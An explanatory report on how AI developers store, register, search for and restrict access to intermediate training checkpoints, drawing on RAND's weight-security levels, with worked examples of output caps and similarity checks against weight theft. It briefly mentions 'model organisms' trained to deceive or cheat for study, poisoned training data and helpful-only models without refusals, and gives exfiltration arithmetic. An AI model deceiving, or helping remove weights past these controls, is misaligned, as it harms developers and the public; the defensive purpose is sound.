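# Handling the intermediate checkpoints of frontier AI models

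## What a training checkpoint is and why one run leaves many

A checkpoint is a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers it has learned, saved at one moment during training. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, train for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the training software saves a new copy every few hours, sometimes every few minutes. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Copies from the first days of a run produce little of use, but those from the last weeks can be nearly as capable as the version released to the public. Some of these later copies lack the training that teaches the released version to refuse dangerous requests.

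The developer picks one of these copies, called the released model, to offer to outsiders. All the others are intermediate checkpoints, including those from earlier in the same run, from parallel attempts and from special-purpose offshoots. The developer has to keep track of them, decide who may use them, protect them from theft, test them, approve them for internal use, and store or delete them. Developers describe this work at some length for released models but say much less about it for intermediate checkpoints, so the public evidence on checkpoints comes mostly from engineering papers on storage and from a few open projects that publish whole series.

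### Weights, steps and stages

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict which token comes next. A training run starts with random weights. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the tokens that actually follow, and calculate the direction in which to change each weight to reduce that error (the gradient). An algorithm called the optimizer then changes every weight slightly in that direction. According to the lists of saved steps in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), training took 143,000 steps for Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, and pretraining took 928,646 steps for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI.

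Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses large amounts of general data. It produces the base model, which will continue any text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and continues with methods that favour better answers over worse ones, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning. A stage can have several parts. The Korean company Upstage pretrained its 102-billion-parameter model, Solar Open, on passages of about 4,000 tokens and then moved to 32,000 and 100,000, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on the 504-chip training system by the cluster-software firm Lablup.

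A copy of the weights is enough to run a model. Picking up training as if nothing had happened takes more. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every single weight: $m$, of recent gradients, and $v$, of their squares. With a learning rate $\eta$, and leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it updates each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

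where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with erratic gradients therefore moves cautiously, and one with small but steady gradients moves further than its gradients alone would take it. These averages are the core of the optimizer state. A run that restarts without them has to build them up again, and its first steps will be badly scaled.

Besides the weights and the optimizer state, a checkpoint holds several smaller items. In the system used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, these include the run's position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the step number and the learning rate schedule (Wan, Han and colleagues, *ByteCheckpoint*, 2024). Thousands of chips each write their own slice of the model, so a checkpoint on disk is a folder rather than a single file. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*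 (2025) reports hundreds to thousands of files per save with DeepSpeed, a common training framework.

### Why developers save so often

The oldest reason to save checkpoints is to recover from crashes. In *Check-N-Run* (2020), Facebook engineers described a checkpoint system built for this purpose, which was limited by storage speed and capacity. It served recommendation models, then the largest models in use. Crashes have since become routine in training language models. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, in the 54 days it spent pretraining the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every half hour. Each time, the run loses whatever it has learned since the last save, plus the time to reload (a median of 31 minutes on Lablup's cluster).

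So how often should a run save? The standard answer is the Young/Daly model, which puts the best interval at roughly

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{2\,C\,M}$$

where $C$ is the training time that one save costs and $M$ the average time between failures. Suppose a save holds up training for one minute. At Llama 3's failure rate the formula gives an interval of about 19 minutes. Lablup's much smaller cluster went down 14 times in 55 days, or once in 94 hours, and there the same one-minute pause gives about an hour and three quarters. (Its actual interval during pretraining was longer, a median of 2.23 hours.) The formula assumes that failures strike at random, which Lablup found not quite true, since operators often stop a run on purpose just after a save. It is a reference point and no more.

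Engineers are making saves faster, which leads to more checkpoints. At ByteDance, saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 chips used to take about 200 seconds on average. Wan and colleagues report that with the new system, which does most of the copying in the background, training pauses for less than 0.6 seconds per save, even on 8,960 chips. With a 0.6-second pause and Llama 3's failure rate, the formula gives a best interval of about two minutes, at which point storage speed and capacity become the limit. Google's PaLM model already had snapshots in memory every ten minutes, with full saves at longer intervals, according to *GoCkpt* (2025).

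Checkpoints also let engineers recover when training goes wrong without crashing, for example when the error rate jumps or a batch of bad data does damage. *GoCkpt* describes the usual remedy, which is to return to the last valid checkpoint and change something before trying again, such as skipping the bad data, adjusting numerical precision or altering part of the architecture. This only works if a checkpoint from before the problem began still exists, so a run that keeps only its newest checkpoint has no protection against a fault that takes days to notice. A developer may also suspend a run to free the chips for something more urgent and resume it later from a checkpoint.

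At ByteDance, though, crash recovery accounts for only a small part of checkpoint loading. Wan and colleagues counted how often, over six months, staff and customers on the company's platform reloaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips. They found 1,870 cases of pretraining resuming, 13,080 of a checkpoint moving from one training stage to another, and 19,844 of a checkpoint going to an evaluation, a test of the model's quality. Resumption makes up about 5% of the total and evaluation 57%. The count leaves out reloads onto an unchanged arrangement, which probably understates resumption, and it includes image and video models. Even so, the counts indicate that checkpoints are more than backups. People and automated jobs load and run them all the time, mostly soon after they are saved.

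The remaining reason to save many checkpoints is research, since scientists who want to know when a model acquires an ability need copies of it from many points in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) traces the order in which abilities emerge by sampling about 20 checkpoints from each of several open models. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues used 32 checkpoints per model. They gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, saved after 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Its own output layer favored "is" as the next word, but the finished model's output layer, applied to the same internal state, favored "are". In the larger Pythia models, the information needed for the right answer was present before it showed in the outputs. Testing only outputs can therefore underrate an early checkpoint. The effect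 appeared in the first few percent of pretraining, in models far smaller than frontier ones, so it is weak evidence about the late checkpoints that matter most for safety.

### How one run branches

One checkpoint can be the starting point for any number of further runs, so the resulting models form a tree. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) sets out several published examples as chains. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 goes from a base model to an SFT version, then a DPO version, then a version trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and finally the "Instruct" model. Each of these is a complete model that somebody could train in another direction. A team at Hugging Face did this with a base model published by the French company Mistral, training it into an SFT version and then into the chat model Zephyr.

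*Coopshift* (2026) covers 21 checkpoints from seven such families, each with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" version. The final training step differs between families, with DPO in some and reinforcement learning in others. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, the SFT and aligned versions are subfolders in a repository of intermediate checkpoints. Developers publish only a selection of their checkpoints. They normally try several post-training recipes on the same base model, with different data or rewards, and drop most of the results. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues recorded 68,621 post-training jobs and 13,727 pretraining jobs in six months that used Megatron-LM, the framework its staff prefer for language models. Most of the post-training jobs will have been small, and some must have failed, but each could leave its own checkpoints.

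One branch that is particularly important for safety is the helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers make these models so that testers can measure what a model can do without refusals getting in the way. A post-training checkpoint saved before refusal training may behave in much the same way, even if nobody intended it to. Outsiders sometimes get a less restricted version too. Before Mistral publishes its newest model, Mistral Large 4, cybersecurity experts and government authorities are to test a version with fewer safety restrictions, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. A less restricted version can be a separately trained set of weights or the same weights behind looser filters, and only separately trained weights add to the developer's stored models.

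Some copies of a model differ only in precision. Developers store each weight in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and answers faster. Mistral offers its 119-billion-parameter Small 4 in an 8-bit version for the best accuracy and a 4-bit version that saves memory but does worse on long texts. It calls both versions checkpoints. Lower precision also lets people with less hardware run a model. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the 16-bit version of the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 needs several servers, the 8-bit version fits on one server with H200 or B200 chips, and the 4-bit version fits on one with the older H100 or A100.

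### How large a checkpoint is

The size follows from one multiplication:

$$\text{size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Sixteen bits (two bytes) per weight is more than enough to run a model. During training, chips do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, but the individual weight updates are so small that rounding would erase many of them, so the optimizer updates a 32-bit (four-byte) master copy of the weights. The two Adam averages also take 32 bits each, which brings the total to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes per parameter.

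Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral (2026). Only 52 billion are active at any one time, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, but a checkpoint has to store all of them. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 2.1 terabytes. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint that can resume training takes up 12.6 terabytes. These are calculations from the parameter count, and Mistral's actual training files may use another format.

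Published sizes fall close to the formula:

- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state, exactly 12 bytes per parameter.
- *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) has 980 gigabytes for the same number of parameters. That is 14 bytes, which is what one gets by saving the 16-bit working copy next to the 32-bit one.
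- On the cluster that trained Solar Open, Lablup measured about 20 gigabytes written per server at each save. Over 60 servers that makes 1.2 terabytes, or just under 12 bytes for each of 102 billion parameters.

So someone who only wants to run the model has no use for five sixths of a resumable checkpoint. They need the 2.1 terabytes of weights, or about half a terabyte after compression to 4 bits. The optimizer state matters for continuing the same training run. Post-training can start with a fresh optimizer, so someone retraining the model for another purpose can also do without it.

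Some systems save only what has changed since the last full checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a size of 5 to 20 gigabytes for such a file when the model has 70 billion parameters. The model can't be run from this file without the full checkpoint it modifies.

### How many checkpoints a run leaves

Suppose, with invented but plausible settings, that a run lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. It writes 90 × 24 = 2,160 checkpoints. If the software keeps the ten newest and one from each day, and deletes the rest, about 100 remain at the end. Keeping a second copy of each, perhaps in another building, makes about 200. At Mistral Large 4's size, all 2,160 resumable checkpoints would fill about 27 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), the 100 about 1.3, and the 200 about 2.5. A 90-day run is realistic. Llama 3's pretraining took 54 days, and BLOOM, an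 open model with 176 billion parameters, trained for three and a half months. Mistral built Large 4 over two months on 4,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*.

Documented company practice differs from this illustration mainly in how much is kept. Lablup detected 523 saves over 55 days on a cluster that five companies ran jointly, fewer per day than in the illustration. At 1.2 terabytes each, they come to about 630 terabytes. Data in the cluster's store grew by about 510 terabytes over the same period, and Lablup names the build-up of checkpoint files as the main cause. The store also held other files, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of the saves were still on the disks when the period ended. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues write that all checkpoint files must remain,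 for traceability. Evaluation jobs fetch a new checkpoint soon after it is saved and demand then drops, so the system moves older files from fast disks to slower, cheaper ones without changing their addresses. The company's store holds hundreds of petabytes, enough to fit every checkpoint from a run of the illustrated size.

The figure of 100 is therefore closer to a lower bound, at least for companies with storage to spare. How long to keep checkpoints is a policy choice, and two of the few large operators that describe their storage seem to keep nearly everything. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do the same is unknown, as they do not appear to publish counts. Doubling the figure to allow for copies is also a cautious assumption. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that holds recent changes in a server's own memory and in a neighbouring server's, and sends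 full copies to remote storage, so one save is in several places by design. Staff also make copies by hand, which may not be recorded in any system.

Two open projects, *LLM360* (2023) and the Allen Institute for AI's *OLMo* (2024), set out to publish entire training runs, which lets outsiders see what a dense series of checkpoints looks like. *LLM360*'s first models included the 7-billion-parameter Amber.

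| Series | Published checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | up to 150 | *LLM360* |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 10 | *LLM360* |
| Pythia | 154 per model | *LLM360* |
| OLMo (February 2024) | more than 500, one every 1,000 steps | *OLMo* |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, post-training only | 7 | *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* |

Pythia saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training started, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at intervals of a thousand steps up to step 143,000. The early saves are closer together because a model changes fastest at the beginning. The projects in the table chose their schedules for research and trained models a small fraction of the size of Mistral Large 4, so the table does not show what a frontier developer keeps. It does show that organisations with modest means can manage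 hundreds of checkpoints from one run. Most developers do not publish theirs, and *LLM360* lists intermediate weights and optimizer states among the things that developers had come to disclose less and less.

### Which weights are secret

The best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep a model's weights secret even after releasing it. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. A thief who copied the weights would be taking a secret, just as with any other checkpoint. At such a company, released models and intermediate checkpoints are both secret files held by the same organization, but they are used differently. Released models run on many servers and answer the public's questions behind filters and monitoring, while intermediate checkpoints sit in research storage and are used by staff and automated jobs.

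Unlike closed developers, open-weight developers publish the files of the models they release for anyone to download. After that, there is nothing left to steal in the released version, but the developer can still keep earlier and parallel versions secret. Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, with access through its own servers. CNA reported that the model would become publicly available on October 27, while Mistral's model page dates general availability to November 5. Until Mistral publishes the files, Large 4 is in the same position as a closed model.

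The preview also blurs the line between released and intermediate checkpoints, because customers were using a checkpoint from the middle of a run. Mistral said at the launch that the reinforcement learning run behind it was "still in flight", as ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes the company, and it expected large improvements in the following weeks.

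## Listing every checkpoint and tracing its copies

A developer can protect only the copies of a checkpoint that it knows about. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways in which attackers could steal model weights. One is to find an additional copy with weaker security than the main one. Some of these copies are made deliberately, such as backups or research teams' local copies, but the security team does not know about them or has not protected them properly. Others are left behind by accident. RAND gives the example of training checkpoints that stay on a disk after the run without anybody knowing.

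RAND's real-world cases under this heading come from outside AI. Thieves stole a laptop onto which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had copied the personal data of 17.5 million people, and attackers got Uber's user data through backups stored in a less secure environment than its live systems. These cases are evidence about how organisations lose data in general, but the same weakness readily applies to checkpoints. If a run leaves 200 copies, securing 199 of them well does not protect the last one.

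### What RAND asks for

RAND grades protection in five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL1 provides little control over copies, since weights are expected to be stored mostly, but not always, in guarded data centres.

RAND's SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target. At this level, weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops. They must be encrypted, and every access must be logged. RAND accepts that a researcher may copy the weights to another server without anyone tracking the copy. But the same rules apply to that copy, so the developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

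SL3, which should also stop criminal syndicates and insiders, no longer allows individual researchers to copy the weights. The weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, which may hold separate copies for training, research and production. The number of full copies is fixed in advance, several people must approve each one, and the developer records it.

An SL2 developer can discover a copy after somebody has made it, while an SL3 developer should know about it beforehand. Both need a list, because a search that finds 212 copies is of little use to a security team that does not know how many there should be. RAND also treats gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed on what SL2 should contain but differed more over the details of SL3.

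### What a checkpoint register records

RAND asks for searches and records but does not prescribe a form for them. The fields below are inferred from the information needed for later steps in handling a checkpoint, and are separate from any legal requirements.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Identifier and file hashes | Telling this set of weights from every other |
| Parent checkpoint | Finding everything that descends from a faulty or stolen checkpoint |
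| Training stage | Separating base models from post-trained ones, and noting the purpose of special versions |
| Safety training | Whether the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, or has unlearned it |
| Tests done | Which results apply to exactly these weights |
| Locations | Every copy, including backups and copies outside the company |
| Responsible person | Somebody to ask, and to approve changes |
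| Expiry date | When to delete the copy or justify keeping it |

The identifier cannot be the product name, because names and weights do not match one to one. Anthropic sells the same weights as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 runs behind filters that block more. Anthropic has also released two different models called Claude Sonnet 3.5, and lists the later one as "Claude Sonnet 3.5 (New)".

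The parent field links each entry in the register to the checkpoint it came from. Suppose engineers discover that a batch of training data was poisoned, meaning that somebody planted text in it to make the model misbehave. They can use the field to find every checkpoint saved after that batch and every model built from one of them, instead of having to ask colleagues.

The "training stage" field needs more values than pretraining and post-training. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, lists several kinds of model that developers should inventory. They include helpful-only models, models built for internal jobs such as monitoring other models, and models with extra training in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity. The list also includes "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or cheat so that they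 can study the behaviour. Any of these could be more dangerous than the released model if stolen. According to the essay, some may never be evaluated because nobody intends to release them. An empty "tests done" field in the register would show this. The essay also suggests inventorying training data and proprietary algorithms.

A complete register needs protection comparable to that of the weights, because a thief could use it to find the least protected copies.

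### Why a hash is not enough

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 method. Identical files always give the same string, and changing a single bit gives a different one, so hashes are a reliable way to confirm that a copy is exact. RAND's SL3 already includes frequent hash comparisons between the developer's security software and a protected reference copy.

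The weakness is that a hash identifies the file, while a thief wants the model. Several ordinary operations change the file and leave a perfectly usable model:

- Dropping the optimizer state.
- Repackaging the same numbers in another format, or splitting them over a different number of files.
- Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits. RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently.
- Training the model further, which changes nearly all the weights a little.

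A model's weights consist of many tables of numbers, so the register can easily store a hash for each table rather than each file. These hashes still match after a copy is repackaged or its optimizer state is removed, but not after compression or further training, which change the numbers.

For those cases, the search has to compare the weights directly. Take a sample of weights $a_i$ from a registered checkpoint and the weights $b_i$ at the same positions in the unknown file, and calculate their cosine similarity:

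$$s = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Exact copies give $s = 1$. Two models trained from different random weights give $s$ near 0, because their weights at any one position are unrelated. With $n$ sampled weights that scatter evenly around zero, chance produces values of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million weights.

Compression barely moves the result. Suppose the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the software rounds them to 16 levels (4 bits) covering three standard deviations either side of zero. The levels are then $6\sigma/16 = 0.375\sigma$ apart. Rounding to a grid with spacing $d$ adds an error with variance of about $d^2/12$, here $0.012\sigma^2$, so

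$$s \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.012}} \approx 0.994$$

There is no mistaking that for chance. Light further training also leaves $s$ close to 1.

This method identifies a file's family more reliably than the exact checkpoint, because checkpoints from days 87 and 88 of the same run are also very similar. If the file was compressed by a fixed procedure, engineers can identify the checkpoint by compressing each candidate the same way and seeing which result matches the file. Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat the comparison by reordering the units inside a network's layers and making the matching change in the next layer, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the network's answers. If a copy is in an encrypted archive, a search can reveal only its size. These searches therefore mainly catch copies left through carelessness, such as the forgotten checkpoints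 RAND describes.

### One checkpoint and its copies

In this hypothetical example, file sizes are calculated for a model as large as Mistral Large 4. A training run has ended with 98 checkpoints, each stored in two buildings, for a total of 196 copies. The researchers choose checkpoint K88, saved on day 88 of 90, for further work.

They copy the weights to the research cluster without the optimizer state. There they post-train the model, which includes teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The operations team compresses the result to 4 bits, for staff to use. Finally an outside tester, which runs models on its own servers, receives a copy. (If the tester had used the model on the developer's servers, there would be an access record and no new copy.)

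| Checkpoint | Parent | Size | Safety training | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K88 | day 87 of the run | 12.6 TB | no | training cluster and second building |
| K88-W, weights only | K88 | 2.1 TB | no | research cluster |
| K88-A, post-trained | K88-W | 2.1 TB | yes | research cluster and outside tester |
| K88-A4, 4-bit | K88-A | 0.5 TB | yes | serving cluster |

That adds four copies, bringing the register to 200. The tester's copy has the same hashes as the one on the research cluster, so it needs only a second location under K88-A, along with a contact at the tester and an expiry date. K88-A4 needs its own entry and tests because compression can change how a model behaves, so results for K88-A may not apply to it.

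K88-W is the most concerning copy because it has nearly all the capability of the finished model, has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and is kept in an environment where many people run experiments. A register that listed only product names would omit it.

### 212 copies found, 200 registered

A month later the security team searches all of the company's storage. It lists every folder above a certain size, compares hashes, and samples the weights of any that do not match. RAND points out that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor, and even K88-A4, at half a terabyte, is hard to overlook. The team needs the decryption keys for all the storage it searches, which makes the search tool one of the most sensitive programs in the company.

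The search finds 212 copies, while the register lists 200. Of the copies found, 197 match the register and 15 are unregistered. Three registered copies are missing, so the net difference of twelve is smaller than the number of unregistered copies.

One of the missing copies is at the tester, where the search cannot reach, so the team asks the tester to confirm in writing where the copy is and what the tester has made from it. Another is an old checkpoint that a clean-up job deleted without updating the register. The team closes that entry after finding the deletion in the logs. The last is K88-W. A researcher converted it to a different file format and deleted the original, so the converted copy appears among the 15 unknown copies with new file hashes. The hashes of the individual tables match, so the team joins the two records.

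| Unregistered copies | Number | How they arose | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted K88-W | 1 | Change of file format | Updates the existing entry |
| Transfer leftovers | 4 | A copying tool parked files on an intermediate server | Deletes them and fixes the tool |
| Backups | 4 | A nightly job backed up the research storage, weights included | Deletes them and excludes weights from the job |
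| Evaluation caches | 3 | Test jobs kept a local copy to start faster | Deletes them and sets automatic expiry |
| New variants of K88-A | 2 | A researcher trained away the refusals for an experiment | Registers them with parent, tests due and owner |
| Unexplained | 1 | Nobody claims it | Isolates it, and checks who made it and who has read it |

The eleven deletions leave 201 copies on the company's storage, and the tester's copy brings the total to 202. This matches the register, which has lost one entry for the deleted checkpoint and gained three for the two variants and the isolated copy.

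The two variants are the most important find, although a search by hash alone would have shown them only as two large unidentified folders. Only the unexplained copy calls for an incident investigation from the start, but the team should check the access logs of the leftovers and backups before deleting them, since a thief could have used any of them. The search can't find a copy that has already left the company. Theft leaves the original in place, so the number of copies inside the company stays the same.

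### Two models that leaked

RAND writes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cites press reports from March 2023 on Meta's LLaMA and from January 2024 on a Mistral model. According to the headline of the second report, Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

After a leak like this, comparing the leaked files with the register can help the developer establish which checkpoint they came from, whether that version had safety training, and who held a copy in that form. If all the holders received identical files, the developer can't tell whose copy leaked. To be able to tell, it would have to give each recipient a slightly different copy, for example by altering the least significant digits of some weights, and register each version's hashes separately. Such a mark is easily lost, because compressing the weights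 to 4 bits rounds those digits away.

A register can't recover leaked weights, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. The developer can still protect related models that have not leaked, such as a helpful-only version or a later checkpoint, and can use the register's parent field to identify them.

### What developers publish

Detailed registers are not public, and publishing one would help thieves. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the leading developers keep one that covers every checkpoint. The closest public document is an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which lists the models the company serves externally and internally.

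The table in the appendix has eight rows. Three are for individual commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), and the others are for groups, including older models, versions for US national security users, and models that Anthropic uses only internally. The internal models do narrow jobs, such as producing training data, or are used for research. Anthropic stated that none of them was more capable than Opus 4.6. Each row describes who uses the models, how capable they are, and what is known about their alignment (whether they might pursue goals their developer did not intend). Anthropic lists alignment as "not evaluated" for the small special-purpose models that it runs in its products and for models that it or its customers have fine-tuned.

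*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the appendix as an example of a public inventory but criticises its grouping. According to the essay, internal derivatives of Opus 4.6 appear to be listed under "Claude Opus 4.6", even where they differ from the public version and Anthropic has no plan to release them. This criticism is partly fair. The table has a separate row for internal models, and Anthropic assesses a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals elsewhere in the report, but a reader cannot tell how many such versions exist or which row each belongs to. Anthropic says it uses categories because many of the models are too weak or too little used to pose much risk, whatever their alignment.

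That reasoning suits the report's main question, which is how much harm could come from models in use, but it suits theft less well. A thief could want a checkpoint whether or not Anthropic's staff use it, and an inventory of the models the company serves leaves out checkpoints that are only in storage. The appendix also doesn't give the locations or number of copies. Elsewhere, the report describes technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. These controls correspond to RAND's option of preventing copies that break the rules, but they would not stop extra copies within the perimeter.

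An inventory like this also goes out of date quickly. The February report makes claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By April 2026, Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next report, in August, covered events up to July 15 and disclosed two internal models under the placeholder names Model 1 and Model 2. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 1 as similar to Mythos 5 and Model 2 as somewhat more capable and for internal use only.

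Anthropic has more unreleased models than these two. It told the news site Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It did not say how many there are.

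## Deciding who may use or copy a checkpoint

Once a developer knows where every copy of a checkpoint is and who is responsible for it, the person responsible has to decide who else may use it and how. This is fairly easy for released closed models, because customers only exchange text with them and cannot open the weights file. Intermediate checkpoints are mostly used by researchers, who write their own programs and run them on the machines that hold the checkpoint. A program that can load the weights can usually also save them elsewhere.

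A researcher who wants to train K88-W further, the weights-only copy on the research cluster in the example above, needs a program that reads all 2.1 terabytes. If nothing on the cluster limits that program, the researcher can also send the weights to another server, and so can a thief who has taken over the researcher's account.

### Why researchers need more than text

Some work on a checkpoint only involves sending it text and reading its replies. A tester who asks it a thousand chemistry questions can use the same kind of interface as a customer. That interface isn't enough for fine-tuning, which continues the training and changes the weights. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service in which the user only uploads examples, but researchers testing new training methods want to change the training procedure itself.

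Debugging needs even wider access. When a run's error rate jumps, an engineer wants to know which layer went wrong, or whether one chip wrote a corrupted slice of the weights to disk. General debugging tools pause the program and print any value in its memory, including the weights.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers. It relies on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. The experiment with "The keys to the cabinet", described earlier, also relied on them, since He and colleagues had to feed the internal state of one checkpoint into the output layer of another. Activations can take up a lot of storage. If a model has 80 layers and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, it produces 1.6 megabytes of activations per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a 1,000-token document.

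Under RAND's SL2, the whole relevant development team may access the weights directly, provided that they work from the internal network, confirm their identity with a hardware security key, and leave a record that nobody can edit. At SL3, even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because reading them makes copying trivial. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows break this rule. Popular software for debugging and interpretability research, for example, gave its users full access to the weights. Developers do not appear to have published whether they have replaced these tools since.

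### Three ways to work with weights without taking them

RAND offers three alternatives for Security Level 3 (SL3), and every interface to every copy of the weights has to satisfy at least one. A security team may reject some of these alternatives or add its own.

A reviewed interface limits users to functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers can only send text and receive tokens. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. The first takes embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, runs them through the model and returns the final layer's outputs. The researcher's own code compares these outputs with the desired answers and calculates the gradients for the final layer. The second function carries those gradients backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. The server can apply the weight updates itself,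 so the weights never have to leave it.

The review has to catch code that leaks weights indirectly, as well as copy commands. If a function reads a single weight at a position the user chooses, someone could copy the whole model by running it once for every position. RAND also warns against letting users supply any loss function (the formula that measures the model's error) and see the result, because a user could define the "error" as the value of one weight, read it, and repeat this for the next.

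The second alternative lets researchers run any code on a secure server, but limits how much data they can take out. This suits those who don't know in advance what they will need to look at.

In the third, researchers work with the weights on a network with no outside connection, and there is no limit on output. Staff disable USB and Bluetooth on the computers, and guards make sure that no storage or other electronic device enters or leaves the room. People can still leave with what they remember or write on paper, but RAND assumes this is very little information. RAND considers this arrangement promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale. It also expects that it may become harder over time to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

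| Kind of access | What the user can do | What protects the weights | RAND's suggested ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed interface for research | Call a fixed set of functions | The security team has certified each function | No number, only people with a concrete need |
| Capped output | Run any code | Very little data can leave the server | 100 people |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see all the output | No connections, and no devices in or out | 50 people |
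| Making a full copy | Create another complete set of weights | Several people approve each copy, one of them an executive | 20 people |

### Working out an output cap

RAND's example of a capped server accepts code and data freely but emits no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Over a year that comes to

$$400\ \text{KB} \times 24 \times 365 \approx 3.5\ \text{GB}$$

or 0.35% of a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte. This is within the limit of 1% a year that RAND gives as an example. It is also more than anyone can read. RAND puts a researcher's reading speed at no more than about 100 bits a second, and 400 kilobytes an hour is nearly 900.

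RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. A single researcher who used the whole quota for theft would have 12 gigabytes after a year, which is of little use. Fifty of them would have

$$50 \times 1\ \text{GB} \times 12 = 600\ \text{GB}$$

or 60% of the model, sixty times the 1% limit. The researchers wouldn't have to conspire, because an attacker who controlled the system that grants the quotas could use all of them. So the developer has to cap the total as well as each person's share. A total of 1% a year leaves each of the fifty researchers about 17 megabytes a month.

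The 600 gigabytes would be more than enough. Because compressed models remain usable, RAND advises developers to assume a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight. If the terabyte consists of 16-bit weights, the thief needs 250 gigabytes. For models built from many specialised parts, like Mistral Large 4, RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. With both reductions, the thief would need only about 63 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the original. RAND's rule of thumb is to treat the model as at least ten times smaller than it is in memory.

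| Assumed target (1 TB model) | Data to take out | Fifty full quotas | One server at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits of every weight | 1,000 GB | 20 months | 285 years |
| 4 bits of every weight | 250 GB | 5 months | 71 years |
| A tenth of the size in memory | 100 GB | 2 months | 29 years |

Under the last assumption, even the 400-kilobyte server would leak 3.5% of the target in a year. To keep the leak to 1% a year, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 114 kilobytes an hour.

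The output cap has to cover a whole family of related checkpoints, which the parent field in the register can identify. If forty checkpoints from the last weeks of a run each sit behind their own capped server, and each server emits 3.5 gigabytes a year, together they emit 140. Neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that a thief could probably take a different slice of the weights from each and assemble a working model.

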